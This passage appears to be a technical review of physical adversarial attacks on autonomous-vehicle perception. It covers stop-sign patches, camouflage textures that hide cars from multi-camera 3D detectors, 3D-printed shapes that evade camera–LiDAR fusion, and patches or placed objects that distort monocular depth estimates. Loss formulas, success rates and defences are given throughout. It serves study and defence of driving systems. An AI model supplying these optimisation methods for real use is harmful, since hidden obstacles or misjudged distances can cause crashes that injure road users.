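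Independence is a strong assumption, because a pattern that works in one stretch is likely to work in the next, where the light and angle are similar. If the pattern always worked in either every stretch or none, the overall figure would be 90%, so the true value probably lies between 35% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues rescored the three attacks on filmed stop signs. The transfer columns are averages over six other detectors:

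| Attack | White-box, average over bands | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over bands | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A low success rate in one distance band is enough to make the product low. White-box RP2 succeeded in at least 99.9% of frames beyond 20 m but in only 10% at 5 to 10 m, which is why its score is so low. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had an average only about a third of the white-box hiding attack's 87.1%, but its system-level score was 87.6%, and 64.2% on transfer. The rooftop test covered only hiding attacks, so it gives no evidence on whether commercial cars would store a false sign created by an appearing attack.

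These scores depend heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. One second was enough to store a sign in the parked-car test, but the researchers tried nothing shorter, so they averaged the scores over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. For white-box SIB at 30 mph, the formula gives about 70% if $t$ is one second and practically zero if it is 0.05 seconds, and the average over the full range is the 45.1% in the table.

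### What the rooftop test leaves open

The tests were run at 5 mph, the speed limit on the parking structure, which made the attacks harder. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it gets about six times as many chances to detect the sign. Suppose again that an attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9 at each chance, and that storing a sign takes one second. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the attack would hide the sign on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and on 68% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore succeed more often at road speed.

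Wang and colleagues also tested each combination only three times. A pattern that works half the time would fail all three tests in one case out of eight. The 84 failures together show that these attacks don't work on cars in general, but any single combination could still have a moderate success rate. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 repeats would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed too much in that time for a fair comparison.

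They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four. Because the cars are anonymous, it is also hard for other researchers to repeat the test on C2 or check whether a software update has fixed the problem. The test recorded what the screen displayed, so it doesn't show whether an automated car with the same software would have driven through the stop sign.

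### One patch optimised on several detectors

The rooftop results make transfer the main obstacle for an attacker, and newer work tries to improve it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe a method called AdvAD. It optimises one patch $p$ on several detectors at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

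$$\min_p \sum_{m} \alpha_m L_m(p).$$

A pattern that exploits a quirk of one detector has little effect on the others, so optimising the sum favours patterns that exploit shared weaknesses. The weights $\alpha_m$ change during the optimisation to stop one detector from dominating. The final version uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so SSD is the only detector in the tests that was not used to optimise the patch.

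Zhu and colleagues pasted patches onto objects in everyday photographs and measured mean average precision, where a lower score means a stronger attack. They optimised AdvPatch, an earlier method, on YOLOv5 alone.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

AdvAD lowers SSD's score by about five points more than the earlier patch does, and by two to three points more on a second set of photographs, which is a moderate gain in transfer. A patch optimised on both YOLOv5 and SSD lowered SSD's score to 21.0, compared with 32.1 for AdvAD, so the attack is still much weaker without access to the target model. The changing weights seem to matter little, since SSD's score was 32.2 without them. Most of the benefit probably comes from using two detectors.

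AdvAD has not been tested on a full driving system. Zhu and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to render patches on trucks, then ran the detectors on still images taken from several viewpoints. The setup had no tracker, planner or controller, so it could not show whether a car would brake. They also photographed printed patches on vehicles and people, but they report no success rates for these. Optimising on two detectors might let an attacker avoid choosing a single substitute detector. That choice mattered on C2, where RP2 and SIB each hid the stop sign with one substitute and failed with the other. Zhu and colleagues did not try their patch on a commercial car.

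## Hiding vehicles and obstacles from 3D detectors, with one sensor and with two

A stop sign is flat, has a standard design and faces the traffic that has to obey it. A vehicle has curved panels on every side, and an automated car may approach it from behind, head-on or at a junction. A pattern on the tailgate has no effect on a camera that faces the doors. To hide a vehicle from every direction, an attacker has to cover most of its body, and each part of the pattern has to work from every angle at which a camera can record it.

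The detector is also different: a bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector merges images from several cameras into one map of the ground around the car. The car that recorded nuScenes, a widely used dataset of real drives, had six cameras that together covered its whole surroundings. Each cell of the map holds features that summarise what the cameras recorded at that spot, and the detector computes its 3D boxes from these features. When a van spans the edge between two images, both contribute to the same cells, so a pattern that hides the van in only one image may leave enough evidence for the detector to find it.

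### From a 3D model to a printed texture

Repainting a real car thousands of times is impractical, so researchers optimise the pattern on a computer model. They start with a *mesh*, a surface of small triangles in the shape of the vehicle, and a *texture*, a flat image that wraps around the mesh like paint. A renderer draws the textured vehicle from a chosen camera position and places it in a street scene. A loss function then measures how strongly the detector detects the vehicle in the resulting image.

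To improve the texture, the computer has to know how each change of colour would affect the loss. An ordinary renderer outputs only a picture. A *differentiable renderer* also calculates how much each pixel would change if a given point on the texture changed. The chain rule then links the loss to the texture:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \sum_{v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,\frac{\partial I_v}{\partial T}.$$

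Here $T$ is the texture, $I_v$ is the image from view $v$, and $L$ is the loss. The first factor comes from the detector and measures which pixels affect the loss, while the second comes from the renderer and measures which parts of the vehicle produce those pixels. A door that appears in three views gets three corrections, which may conflict. The computer adjusts the texture slightly, samples new positions and backgrounds, and repeats the calculation.

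Early teams worked without a differentiable renderer. According to *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one team trained a neural network to imitate the renderer, and another used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations.

The texture must also be printable and, ideally, inconspicuous. Attackers typically penalise total variation, as in the stop-sign attacks, and limit how far the colours can differ from the original paint. The same procedure can produce textures that cause wrong depth estimates or move a detector's bounding box instead of removing it.

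### BEVCA, an attack on the map itself

Most earlier camouflage lowers a detector's final scores. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues present BEVCA, which attacks the map from which a BEV detector computes those scores. BEVCA tries to make the map look as if the car weren't there. They expected the attack to transfer well because many models and tasks rely on such a map.

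They used the CARLA simulator to create 2,500 scenes with an Audi E-Tron at various positions around the automated car. For every scene they made an identical copy without the Audi. At each step, the software calculates where each of the six cameras is relative to the Audi, so that all six images show the same texture on the same car. Another network adds realistic light and shadow. The target model, BEVFormer-base, then converts both versions of the scene into maps, $B_{\text{adv}}$ with the Audi and $B_{\text{no}}$ without it. The loss is their average difference inside a region $M$ around the Audi's true position:

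$$L_{\text{adv}} = \operatorname{mean}_{M}\,\big|B_{\text{adv}} - B_{\text{no}}\big|.$$

If this reached zero, that part of the map would be the same as for an empty road. Restricting the loss to $M$ is essential because the car takes up only about 3% of the map, and differences elsewhere would otherwise swamp the useful signal.

Lyu and colleagues compared this loss with several alternatives. They report average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

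| What the optimisation lowered | BEVFormer-base's score for the car |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal paint) | 0.618 |
| Difference across the whole map | 0.612 |
| Final detection scores | 0.564 |
| Features in the detection stage | 0.471 |
| Features of the camera images | 0.392 |
| Difference in the map around the car | 0.191 |

The second row also works as a control. The detector found a car with a strange computer-generated texture almost as well as one in normal paint, so a strange texture alone doesn't explain the fall to 0.191.

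Lyu and colleagues then tested the same texture on seven models they hadn't used to optimise it. Three of these perform *segmentation*, labelling each cell of the map as vehicle or not, and their scores measure how well the labelled area overlaps the true one. The last column of this table gives each model's score on the camouflaged car after extra training, a defence described below.

| Model | Normal paint | Best earlier attack | BEVCA | BEVCA after retraining |
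|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.626 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| BEVFormer-base, two tasks | 0.750 | 0.634 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
| BEVFormer-small, two tasks | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.331 | 0.599 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot (segmentation) | 0.509 | 0.306 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer (segmentation) | 0.609 | 0.401 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
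| SinBEVT (segmentation) | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.273 | 0.549 |

The segmentation results are better evidence of transfer than the detection results, because all five detectors belong to the BEVFormer family. BEVCA's margin over earlier attacks is harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues used the earlier attacks' patterns as released, and five of the six target ordinary 2D detectors, so BEVCA had the advantage of being optimised for this test.

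The models also had extra training on simulated scenes, because they had learned from real photographs and performed poorly in CARLA. Without the extra training, BEVFormer-base scored 0.309 on the normally painted car and 0.080 on the camouflaged one.

The camouflage's effectiveness varies with the car's direction and distance. Lyu and colleagues placed the Audi in six directions and at four distances, with 40 scenes for each combination. BEVFormer-base's score averaged 0.253 but ranged from 0.001 at 40 m to 0.641 at 15 m, both in the same direction. At 15 m in that direction, the camouflage apparently had little or no effect. The low scores at 40 m are partly because the detector performs worse at long range.

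### A full-size camouflaged Audi

Lyu and colleagues printed the texture, stuck it to a real Audi and photographed the car with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They collected 150 samples from different distances and angles, and as many of the same car in normal paint and in CNCA, an earlier camouflage. The success rate is the share of normally painted cars detected by a model that it failed to detect under camouflage:

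| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

BEVDet builds its map differently from BEVFormer, so this is evidence that the attack transfers to another design. A detection counted only if its box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box, so the success rates may include cars that the detector found but misplaced, as well as cars it missed entirely. Some of the effect may also come from covering the normal paint, because the test did not include a car with a random pattern for comparison.

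These rates are for the detector alone. A tracker like Apollo's deletes an object after six misses in a row. If the detector missed a car in half of the images and the misses were independent, the chance of six in a row would be under 2%. However, the simulated results suggest that misses cluster at particular angles and distances, so a vehicle approaching from a bad angle could fail to detect the Audi for much longer. The experiment could not test this because it had no tracker or planner.

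### Retraining on the attack

Lyu and colleagues also tried *adversarial training*, a defence in which a model learns from attacked examples labelled with the correct answers. They rendered 500 scenes of the camouflaged Audi, using different camera settings from those in the test scenes, and trained each model further on them. BEVFormer-base's score on the camouflaged car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, close to its score of 0.618 on the car with normal paint.

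The other models recovered unevenly. BEVFormer-small regained less than half of what it had lost. Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on the camouflaged car than it originally had on the normal one, which suggests that part of its gain came simply from more training on simulated scenes.

Lyu and colleagues tested the retrained models only against the camouflage used in the retraining, not against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker would optimise a new texture against the retrained model. This would take little computing, since the original optimisation took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. The paper also doesn't give the retrained models' scores on normally painted cars. The 0.615 is good evidence that a manufacturer can correct for a known pattern, but very little evidence of how the retrained models would handle a new one.

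Simpler defences did worse. Heavily blurring the camera images raised BEVFormer-base's score on the camouflaged car only from 0.191 to 0.283. Low-quality JPEG compression, which can destroy fine adversarial patterns, lowered the score to 0.113.

### Changing light and natural appearance

Printed camouflage can fail when the light changes, and people may notice it. Two other methods from 2026 each address one of these weaknesses, though both papers report tests only on 2D detectors.

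R-PGA, a method by Lou and colleagues, accounts for changes in lighting. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting to reconstruct the car from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs. It stores the surface's own colour separately from the light falling on it, so it can relight the car at every step while optimising a single paint pattern.

R-PGA also changes which views the optimisation uses. Averaging over random views allows a pattern to do well overall while failing from a few difficult angles. Lou and colleagues keep a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of angle, distance and light, and choose combination $i$ with probability

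$$P(c_i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Difficult combinations come up more often, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much more. Lou and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst case. Without this step, average precision across six detectors was 0.097, compared with 0.068 for the full method and 0.613 for a normal car.

For the physical test, they put printed patterns on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m at full size. The detector was YOLOv3, the same one they had used for the optimisation:

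| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| GCAC (2025) | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

GCAC worked well in normal light but hardly at all in low light. R-PGA was more stable as the light changed, but its advantage over ACTIVE, a pattern from 2023, is small. In simulation, R-PGA also transferred poorly to two larger and more capable detectors, lowering DINO's score only from 0.899 to 0.742 and GLIP's from 0.939 to 0.675. R-PGA's objective has no term for natural appearance, so it does nothing to make the pattern less conspicuous.

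Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs so that they resemble either their immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or a building. The training preserves the vehicle's light and dark areas, which show its shape, and rewards the generator when the detector labels the vehicle as background. On everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 85.6 to about 16 on a scale of 100. Blending the vehicles in without the adversarial part lowered it only to about 66.

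In a human study, participants compared this method with two older ones and chose the result that best matched the style of the reference area. They chose this method in 53% of cases when the vehicle imitated its surroundings, and in 85% when it imitated a typical element of the scene. Their judgments of style don't show whether a driver would notice the vehicle.

The method has no 3D model of the vehicle. It edits one photograph from one angle, so edits for the front and the side may not fit together on a real car. Fang and colleagues tested it physically only by projecting 15 edited images onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. All 15 attacks counted as successes, but the detection thresholds were unusually high, at 0.806 for everyday photographs and 0.948 for aerial ones. Some vehicles scored up to about 0.7, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 could still have reported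 them.

There is also evidence from outside driving: in August 2026, a wrapped car defeated surveillance cameras.

### One shape for two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, targeted both sensors at once by changing an object's shape. A dent moves the LiDAR points that fall on it and also changes the object's outline and shading in a camera image. Paint wouldn't move the LiDAR points, because LiDAR measures where surfaces are. The work challenged a common reply to these attacks, that a second sensor will catch the error, which assumes an attacker can't fool every sensor at once.

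The optimisation starts with the mesh of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves its corner points within a set limit. One differentiable renderer simulates the LiDAR and another the camera, each from that sensor's actual position on the car. Penalties keep the surface smooth enough to 3D-print and prevent the object from sinking into the road.

LiDAR detectors add a difficulty. Many of them divide space into cells and calculate summaries for each one, such as the number of points or their average height. A point is either inside a cell or outside it. A small change of shape usually leaves these counts unchanged, so the optimisation gets no hint about which way to move the surface. Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a smooth one. For a cell of length $L$ centred at $u_c$, a point at $u$ counts along one axis as

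$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1-\tanh\!\Big(\mu\big(|u-u_c|-\tfrac{L}{2}\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This value is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, and it changes gradually at the boundary. A larger $\mu$ makes the change steeper. Multiplying the values for the three axes gives the point's membership in the cell.

Cao and colleagues attacked the fusion systems in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Both run separate networks for camera and LiDAR and combine the results by fixed rules. The attack minimised the sum of the two networks' confidence in the object. If neither network detects the object, no rule for combining their results can recover it.

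The attack succeeded in more than 91% of cases, across three types of object and 100 recorded driving scenes for each. It transferred between fusion systems about 75% of the time. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. The camouflage experiments above lack a system-level result like this.

The physical tests provide more limited evidence. A real LiDAR on a vehicle failed to detect the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the test with both sensors used a miniature setup. There, the object evaded both at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. The attack was white-box, and the attacker also needed recordings from the targeted road. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a separate emergency braking system, such as one with radar, might still stop the car, but they call such systems unreliable, citing a study in which those on popular cars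 failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

### Attacks through the camera alone

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, found that an attacker can succeed by fooling only the camera, whereas Cao and colleagues had assumed that both sensors must be fooled. Their attack needs only a printed patch, while earlier attacks on fusion used 3D-printed objects or lasers aimed at the LiDAR. They studied six models in which a neural network merges camera and LiDAR data before detection. There, corrupted camera features mix with correct LiDAR features, and the system may have no separate LiDAR detection to fall back on.

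They first measured which parts of an image an attacker could exploit. The optimisation adjusts a set of pixel changes $p$ and a mask $M$, which sets how strongly the changes apply at each place. It minimises

$$\overline{s^2} + \lambda\,\overline{M^2},$$

where the first term is the mean squared detection score and the second is the mean squared value of the mask. Every altered area adds to the second term, so the mask stays high only where changes lower the scores most. In four of the models, the sensitive areas lay on the objects themselves. In the other two, both named BEVFusion but developed by different teams, they covered the whole scene, including the road.

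Cheng and colleagues then simulated patches on the road near a stationary car and patches on a target object. They left the LiDAR data unchanged throughout.

| Model | Road patch: average precision for all objects | Object patch: score of the target |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
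| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

A patch on an object lowered that object's score in every model, by an average of 79% in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only BEVFormer, so LiDAR helped a little. Road patches harmed only the two BEVFusion models, possibly because these merge camera and LiDAR features in a shared bird's-eye-view map and the other four don't.

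For their physical test, Cheng and colleagues restaged a nuScenes scene with volunteers, photographed it with and without a printed patch, and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 frames. The LiDAR points still came from the original drive, so no LiDAR scanned the restaged scene. The patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217.

### A cone in the detector's memory

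Detectors also use data from earlier frames. BEVFormer carries its map forward from one frame to the next, and many LiDAR detectors combine the latest scan with earlier ones. If an attack affects only the current frame, the detector may still have older evidence of the object. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by simulating one altered traffic cone across all the frames that the detector uses.

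Cui and colleagues model a cone as about 16,000 small flat discs, each with a colour, position and orientation. Their software generates both camera images and LiDAR points from these discs, and recalculates the points for each earlier position of the car. The attack changes the cone's colours within a limit and, for detectors that use LiDAR, can also move the discs by up to 10 cm. It is white-box and entirely digital, since they inserted the cone into nuScenes recordings.

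An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the cone fell below 0.3. For comparison, Cui and colleagues adapted the 2021 attack by Cao's team to the same detectors.

| Change to the cone | BEVFormer (cameras) | DeepInteraction (cameras and LiDAR) | BEVFusion (cameras and LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, adapted 2021 attack | 41.9% | 72.5% | 3.0% |
| Colour, AdvMTO | 85.5% | 100% | 22.9% |
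| Shape, AdvMTO | Not tested | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| Colour and shape, AdvMTO | Not tested | 100% | 80.7% |

The 3.0% is consistent with the original result of over 91%, because Cao and colleagues optimised a shape for each scene, while the adapted version used a single shape for all scenes and targeted a newer detector.

Cui and colleagues attacked BEVFormer's detection scores directly, giving more weight to those near the cone, and it worked well. Lyu and colleagues had little success attacking detection scores. Their target was a car rather than a cone, but the contrast suggests that BEVCA's advantage may come more from concentrating on the target's location than from attacking the map.

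Memory of earlier images gives a detector some protection. When Cui and colleagues kept the altered cone in the current image but replaced it with a normal cone in the earlier ones, the attack's success rate on BEVFormer fell from 86% to 71%. An altered object in the road looks the same in every frame, though, so an attacker normally achieves the higher rate.

The main tests placed the cone only 6.5 m ahead. A car braking at 6 m/s², the hard braking rate used for the stop-sign calculations, can stop within that distance only from about 20 mph or less. In a separate test at 10 m, with a cone optimised for several angles, BEVFormer's average confidence was back up to 0.60, well above the threshold. The two fusion detectors still had averages below 0.2 at 10 m, but Cui and colleagues did not test longer distances. It is therefore unclear whether the cone would stay hidden long enough to cause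 a collision at normal speeds.

### What fusion makes harder

Cui and colleagues also measured each sensor's contribution. They took the cone with altered colour and shape and gave the detector the altered version through the camera, the LiDAR or both, with a normal cone in the remaining data:

| Sensor data showing the altered cone | Hidden from DeepInteraction | Hidden from BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
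| Front camera only | 181 of 181 | 44 of 180 |
| LiDAR only | 51 of 181 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 181 of 181 | 148 of 180 |

On BEVFusion, the second sensor made the attack much harder. Changing only the camera's view hid the cone in about a quarter of cases, and changing the LiDAR data as well raised that to 82%. Changing the LiDAR data means altering the object's shape, which takes more work than printing a pattern. This makes vehicles especially hard to hide, because wrapping a car is much easier than reshaping its bodywork. The shape must also fool the LiDAR from each position where it scans the object.

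LiDAR provided no such protection on DeepInteraction, where changing the camera's view was enough every time. Cheng and colleagues also found that patches on objects lowered scores less on BEVFusion-MIT than on DeepInteraction, but with patches on the road, only BEVFusion was vulnerable. How much a second sensor helps therefore depends on how the network combines the data and where the attacker puts the pattern.

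## Making one camera misjudge distance

Some cars have no second sensor to check the camera's distance estimates. Tesla, for example, has built *monocular depth estimation* into its production cars. This technique computes a distance for every pixel of a single image. An attack on it can make the car misjudge where an object is on the road, even when the car identifies the object correctly.

### Why one image doesn't fix the distance

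An object's height in the image follows the same formula as the width of a stop sign: $h = fH/Z$, for an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ and a focal length of $f$ pixels. Solving for the distance gives

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}.$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high and 20 m away appears 75 pixels tall. A van 3 m high at 40 m and a 7.5 cm toy at 1 m also appear 75 pixels tall. The software knows the focal length $f$ and can measure the height in pixels $h$, but the image doesn't contain the object's real height $H$. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *π-Jack* that a single image is compatible with infinitely many scenes. A network selects one using depth cues, which are regularities in its training images.

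Apparent size is one cue to distance, and the point where an object meets the road is another. If the road is flat and the camera points straight ahead from a height $c$, the road surface at distance $Z$ appears $fc/Z$ pixels below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, a car's tyres appear 75 pixels below the horizon at 20 m and 37.5 pixels below it at 40 m. Perspective lines, such as road edges that converge in the distance, give a scale for objects beside them.

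Zheng, Hu and colleagues studied Monodepth2, a widely used depth network from 2019. They calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's depth estimate for one chosen object. For a car, the most influential pixels were on the road and on a building at the roadside. For a road sign, they were on the pavement and on the trees along the horizon. An attacker may therefore be able to change an object's estimated distance without touching the object.

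Monodepth2 is *self-supervised*, meaning it learns from video or pairs of camera images, without measured distances. During training, the software uses the network's depth estimate to reconstruct a neighbouring image, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the real image. DepthHints and ManyDepth, two other frequent targets of attacks, learn in a similar way.

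### The masked depth loss

The digital attack described earlier moved one object towards a chosen false distance. Physical attacks often just push the object as far away as possible. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,R}\Big[\operatorname{MSE}\big(M \odot D(x')^{-1},\; 0\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is a street scene $R$ with the altered object pasted in after a random change $t$ of size, angle or light. $D(x')$ is the estimated depth map, MSE is the mean squared error, and $M$ is the object's mask, as before. The loss approaches zero as the object's estimated depth approaches infinity. A pixel at 10 m contributes 0.01 and a pixel at 20 m contributes 0.0025, so the optimisation concentrates on the parts of the object whose estimated depth is still small.

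An earlier attack used a mask that covered only the patch, so it mostly changed the patch's estimated depth. Cheng and colleagues extended the mask to the whole object. For a patch covering one ninth of a car's rear, this raised Monodepth2's average error over the car from 8.5 m to 15.0 m. Letting the optimisation choose the patch's position raised the error to 16.8 m. Across nine fixed positions, patches of the same size caused errors from 3.2 m to 15.0 m.

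### Patches on the back of a car

Cheng and colleagues tested their patch digitally by pasting a photographed car into 100 street scenes at a distance of 7 m. They took 7 m as the braking distance at 25 mph, which assumes very hard braking, at almost 9 m/s². The average distance error was 15.2 m on DepthHints and 6.3 m on ManyDepth. They also styled the patch to look like dirt or rust to make it less conspicuous.

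For the physical test, they put a printed patch on a real car and filmed it on three drives. A 3D detector then searched for the car in the estimated depth data:

| | Frames | Average depth error | Frames in which the detector found the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 1,291 | 0.64 m | 90.70% |
| With the patch | 1,278 | 7.77 m | 5.16% |

The drives included turns, shadows and changing backgrounds, so this is better evidence than most physical tests of depth attacks. But like the test of the camouflaged Audi, this one didn't compare the adversarial pattern with an ordinary one, so some of the effect may come from covering the paint.

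In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to spread the error more evenly over the car. They noticed that depth changes quickly under the patch but slowly elsewhere. Their loss therefore squares the remaining error $e$ under the patch and uses $\exp(|e|)$ on the rest of the car. The exponential always has a steeper slope than the square, so the optimisation prioritises the uncovered part.

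Zhao and colleagues covered one ninth of the car and reported an average error of 18 m in the abstract and 19.2 m in the detailed results for Monodepth2. They also reported an effect on 98% of the car's area, but this isn't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 65%. Cheng's team counted a pixel only if its depth changed by at least 10 m, while Zhao's team used a very low threshold on the network's raw output.

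The shape of the patch made almost no difference to how much farther away the car appeared, despite the paper's title. The error was 19.2 m for rectangles and other four-sided patches and 19.3 m for circles. A rectangle with neither its shape nor its position optimised still produced an error of 16.5 m. The new loss mattered more. A loss that squared the error under the patch and ignored the rest of the car produced an error of only 7.3 m.

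All of these figures also come from digital tests. In the physical test, with a real car 7 m from the camera, the errors exceeded 7 m. Zhao and colleagues add that strong light washes out the pattern and that rain, snow and poor visibility weaken it. Their attack could make a car appear nearer or farther in the depth map, but not shift it sideways.

### Textures over the whole car, and projected light

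*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents 3D2Fool, an attack that covers the whole vehicle, like the camouflage against detectors, so that it works from every side. The researchers optimise one small square of texture and repeat it across the bodywork, so the same square can be used on cars, buses and pedestrians. They use the same masked loss and add simulated rain, fog, glare and shadow to the images during optimisation.

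They measured these average errors in the CARLA simulator:

| Depth network | Normal paint | Random texture | 3D2Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 m | 3.07 m | 12.75 m |
| DepthHints | 1.12 m | 2.83 m | 10.31 m |
| ManyDepth | 0.82 m | 1.09 m | 6.78 m |
| RobustDepth | 0.13 m | 0.24 m | 2.24 m |

The random-texture control shows that an unusual appearance accounts for only a small part of the error. RobustDepth resisted the attack best, probably because its developers had trained it on simulated bad weather. On Monodepth2, errors exceeded 20 m when the car was viewed from the side. They were smaller from other directions and declined at distances beyond about 9 m.

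The physical test used 1:24 scale model cars. Across 300 phone photographs, Monodepth2's distance estimates for cars with the printed texture differed from its estimates for plain ones by an average of 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors. These results show that the pattern still affects the network after being printed and photographed, but they don't establish that a full-size car would appear 10 m too far away.

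Projected light can change how an object looks without anyone touching it. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) project a pattern onto an object, photograph it, run the depth network on the photograph and use the score to choose the next patterns. This black-box attack does not require simulating light and reflections, and such simulation had proved unreliable. For example, one pattern erased half of a locker from the simulated depth map but had much less effect when projected onto the physical model.

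All of the physical tests took place in a 1:12 scale model of a room, where parts of lockers, a stove and a sofa merged into the background in the depth map. The method would be hard to use on a road because the projected light is plainly visible and can brighten a surface but not darken it. In one experiment, the search also took about 54,000 photographs of a motionless scene (1,700 rounds of 32 patterns each).

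### Ordinary objects that change the cues

π-Jack exploits the influence of the surroundings directly. Instead of printing a pattern, Zheng, Hu and colleagues place an everyday object, such as a ladder, a flag or a clump of grass, where it changes the estimated depth of something else. If the object resembles the target in structure or texture but stands at a different distance, the network may treat the two as connected. In one scene, a ladder made a distant tree register as almost as close as the ladder. A warning sign had the opposite effect on another tree. It hid the base of the trunk, and the tree merged with a more distant one behind it.

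The attacker needs only the network's depth output and the camera's parameters. The search places a 3D model of the object at many positions in a rendered scene and looks for the one that maximises

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in T} \big|D(u,v) - D_o(u,v)\big|,$$

where $T$ is the target's area in the image, $D$ is the original depth map and $D_o$ is the map with the object in place. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the search counts an error in either direction as a success.

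In 500 composited street scenes, the average error on Monodepth2 was 14.75 m. Errors on DepthHints and ManyDepth were only 2 to 3 m smaller in the same scenes. In 200 real scenes staged at test sites and on closed roads, the average error was 10.14 m. The median error in the composited scenes was largest for trees, at 19.7 m, compared with 11.2 m for vehicles and 10.2 m for traffic signs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, criticise the field's use of targets such as trees and buildings, because their depth does not directly influence driving decisions.

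Misjudging the distance to a building can matter, however, if the error places the building on the road. Zheng, Hu and colleagues also tested π-Jack in a simulator with the driving software Autoware. On an empty road, the attack caused improper lane changes in 63.4% of cases and abrupt braking in 55.0%, and the car left its course and hit something in 23.9%. With other traffic, the car collided with vehicles or pedestrians in 42.4% of cases. None of these failures happened without the attack. In one example, the software placed a distant building on the road ahead and braked, and the vehicle behind ran into the car.

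Chen and colleagues use an image generator to design the object. Their method finds the areas outside the target whose pixels most influence the target's estimated depth. A diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, then paints a plausible object into each area. At every step, the method adjusts the image slightly to increase the depth error. Direct adjustments tend to produce unnatural artefacts, so the method first filters them through the generator's response to small changes, which favours changes that still look like real objects.

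The method was tested on 459 real driving scenes. The table gives the average relative increase in the target's estimated depth, so 0.50 means that an estimate of 20 m would become 30 m. AdvRM is an earlier attack that disguises a patch as a road marking.

| Depth network | AdvRM | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
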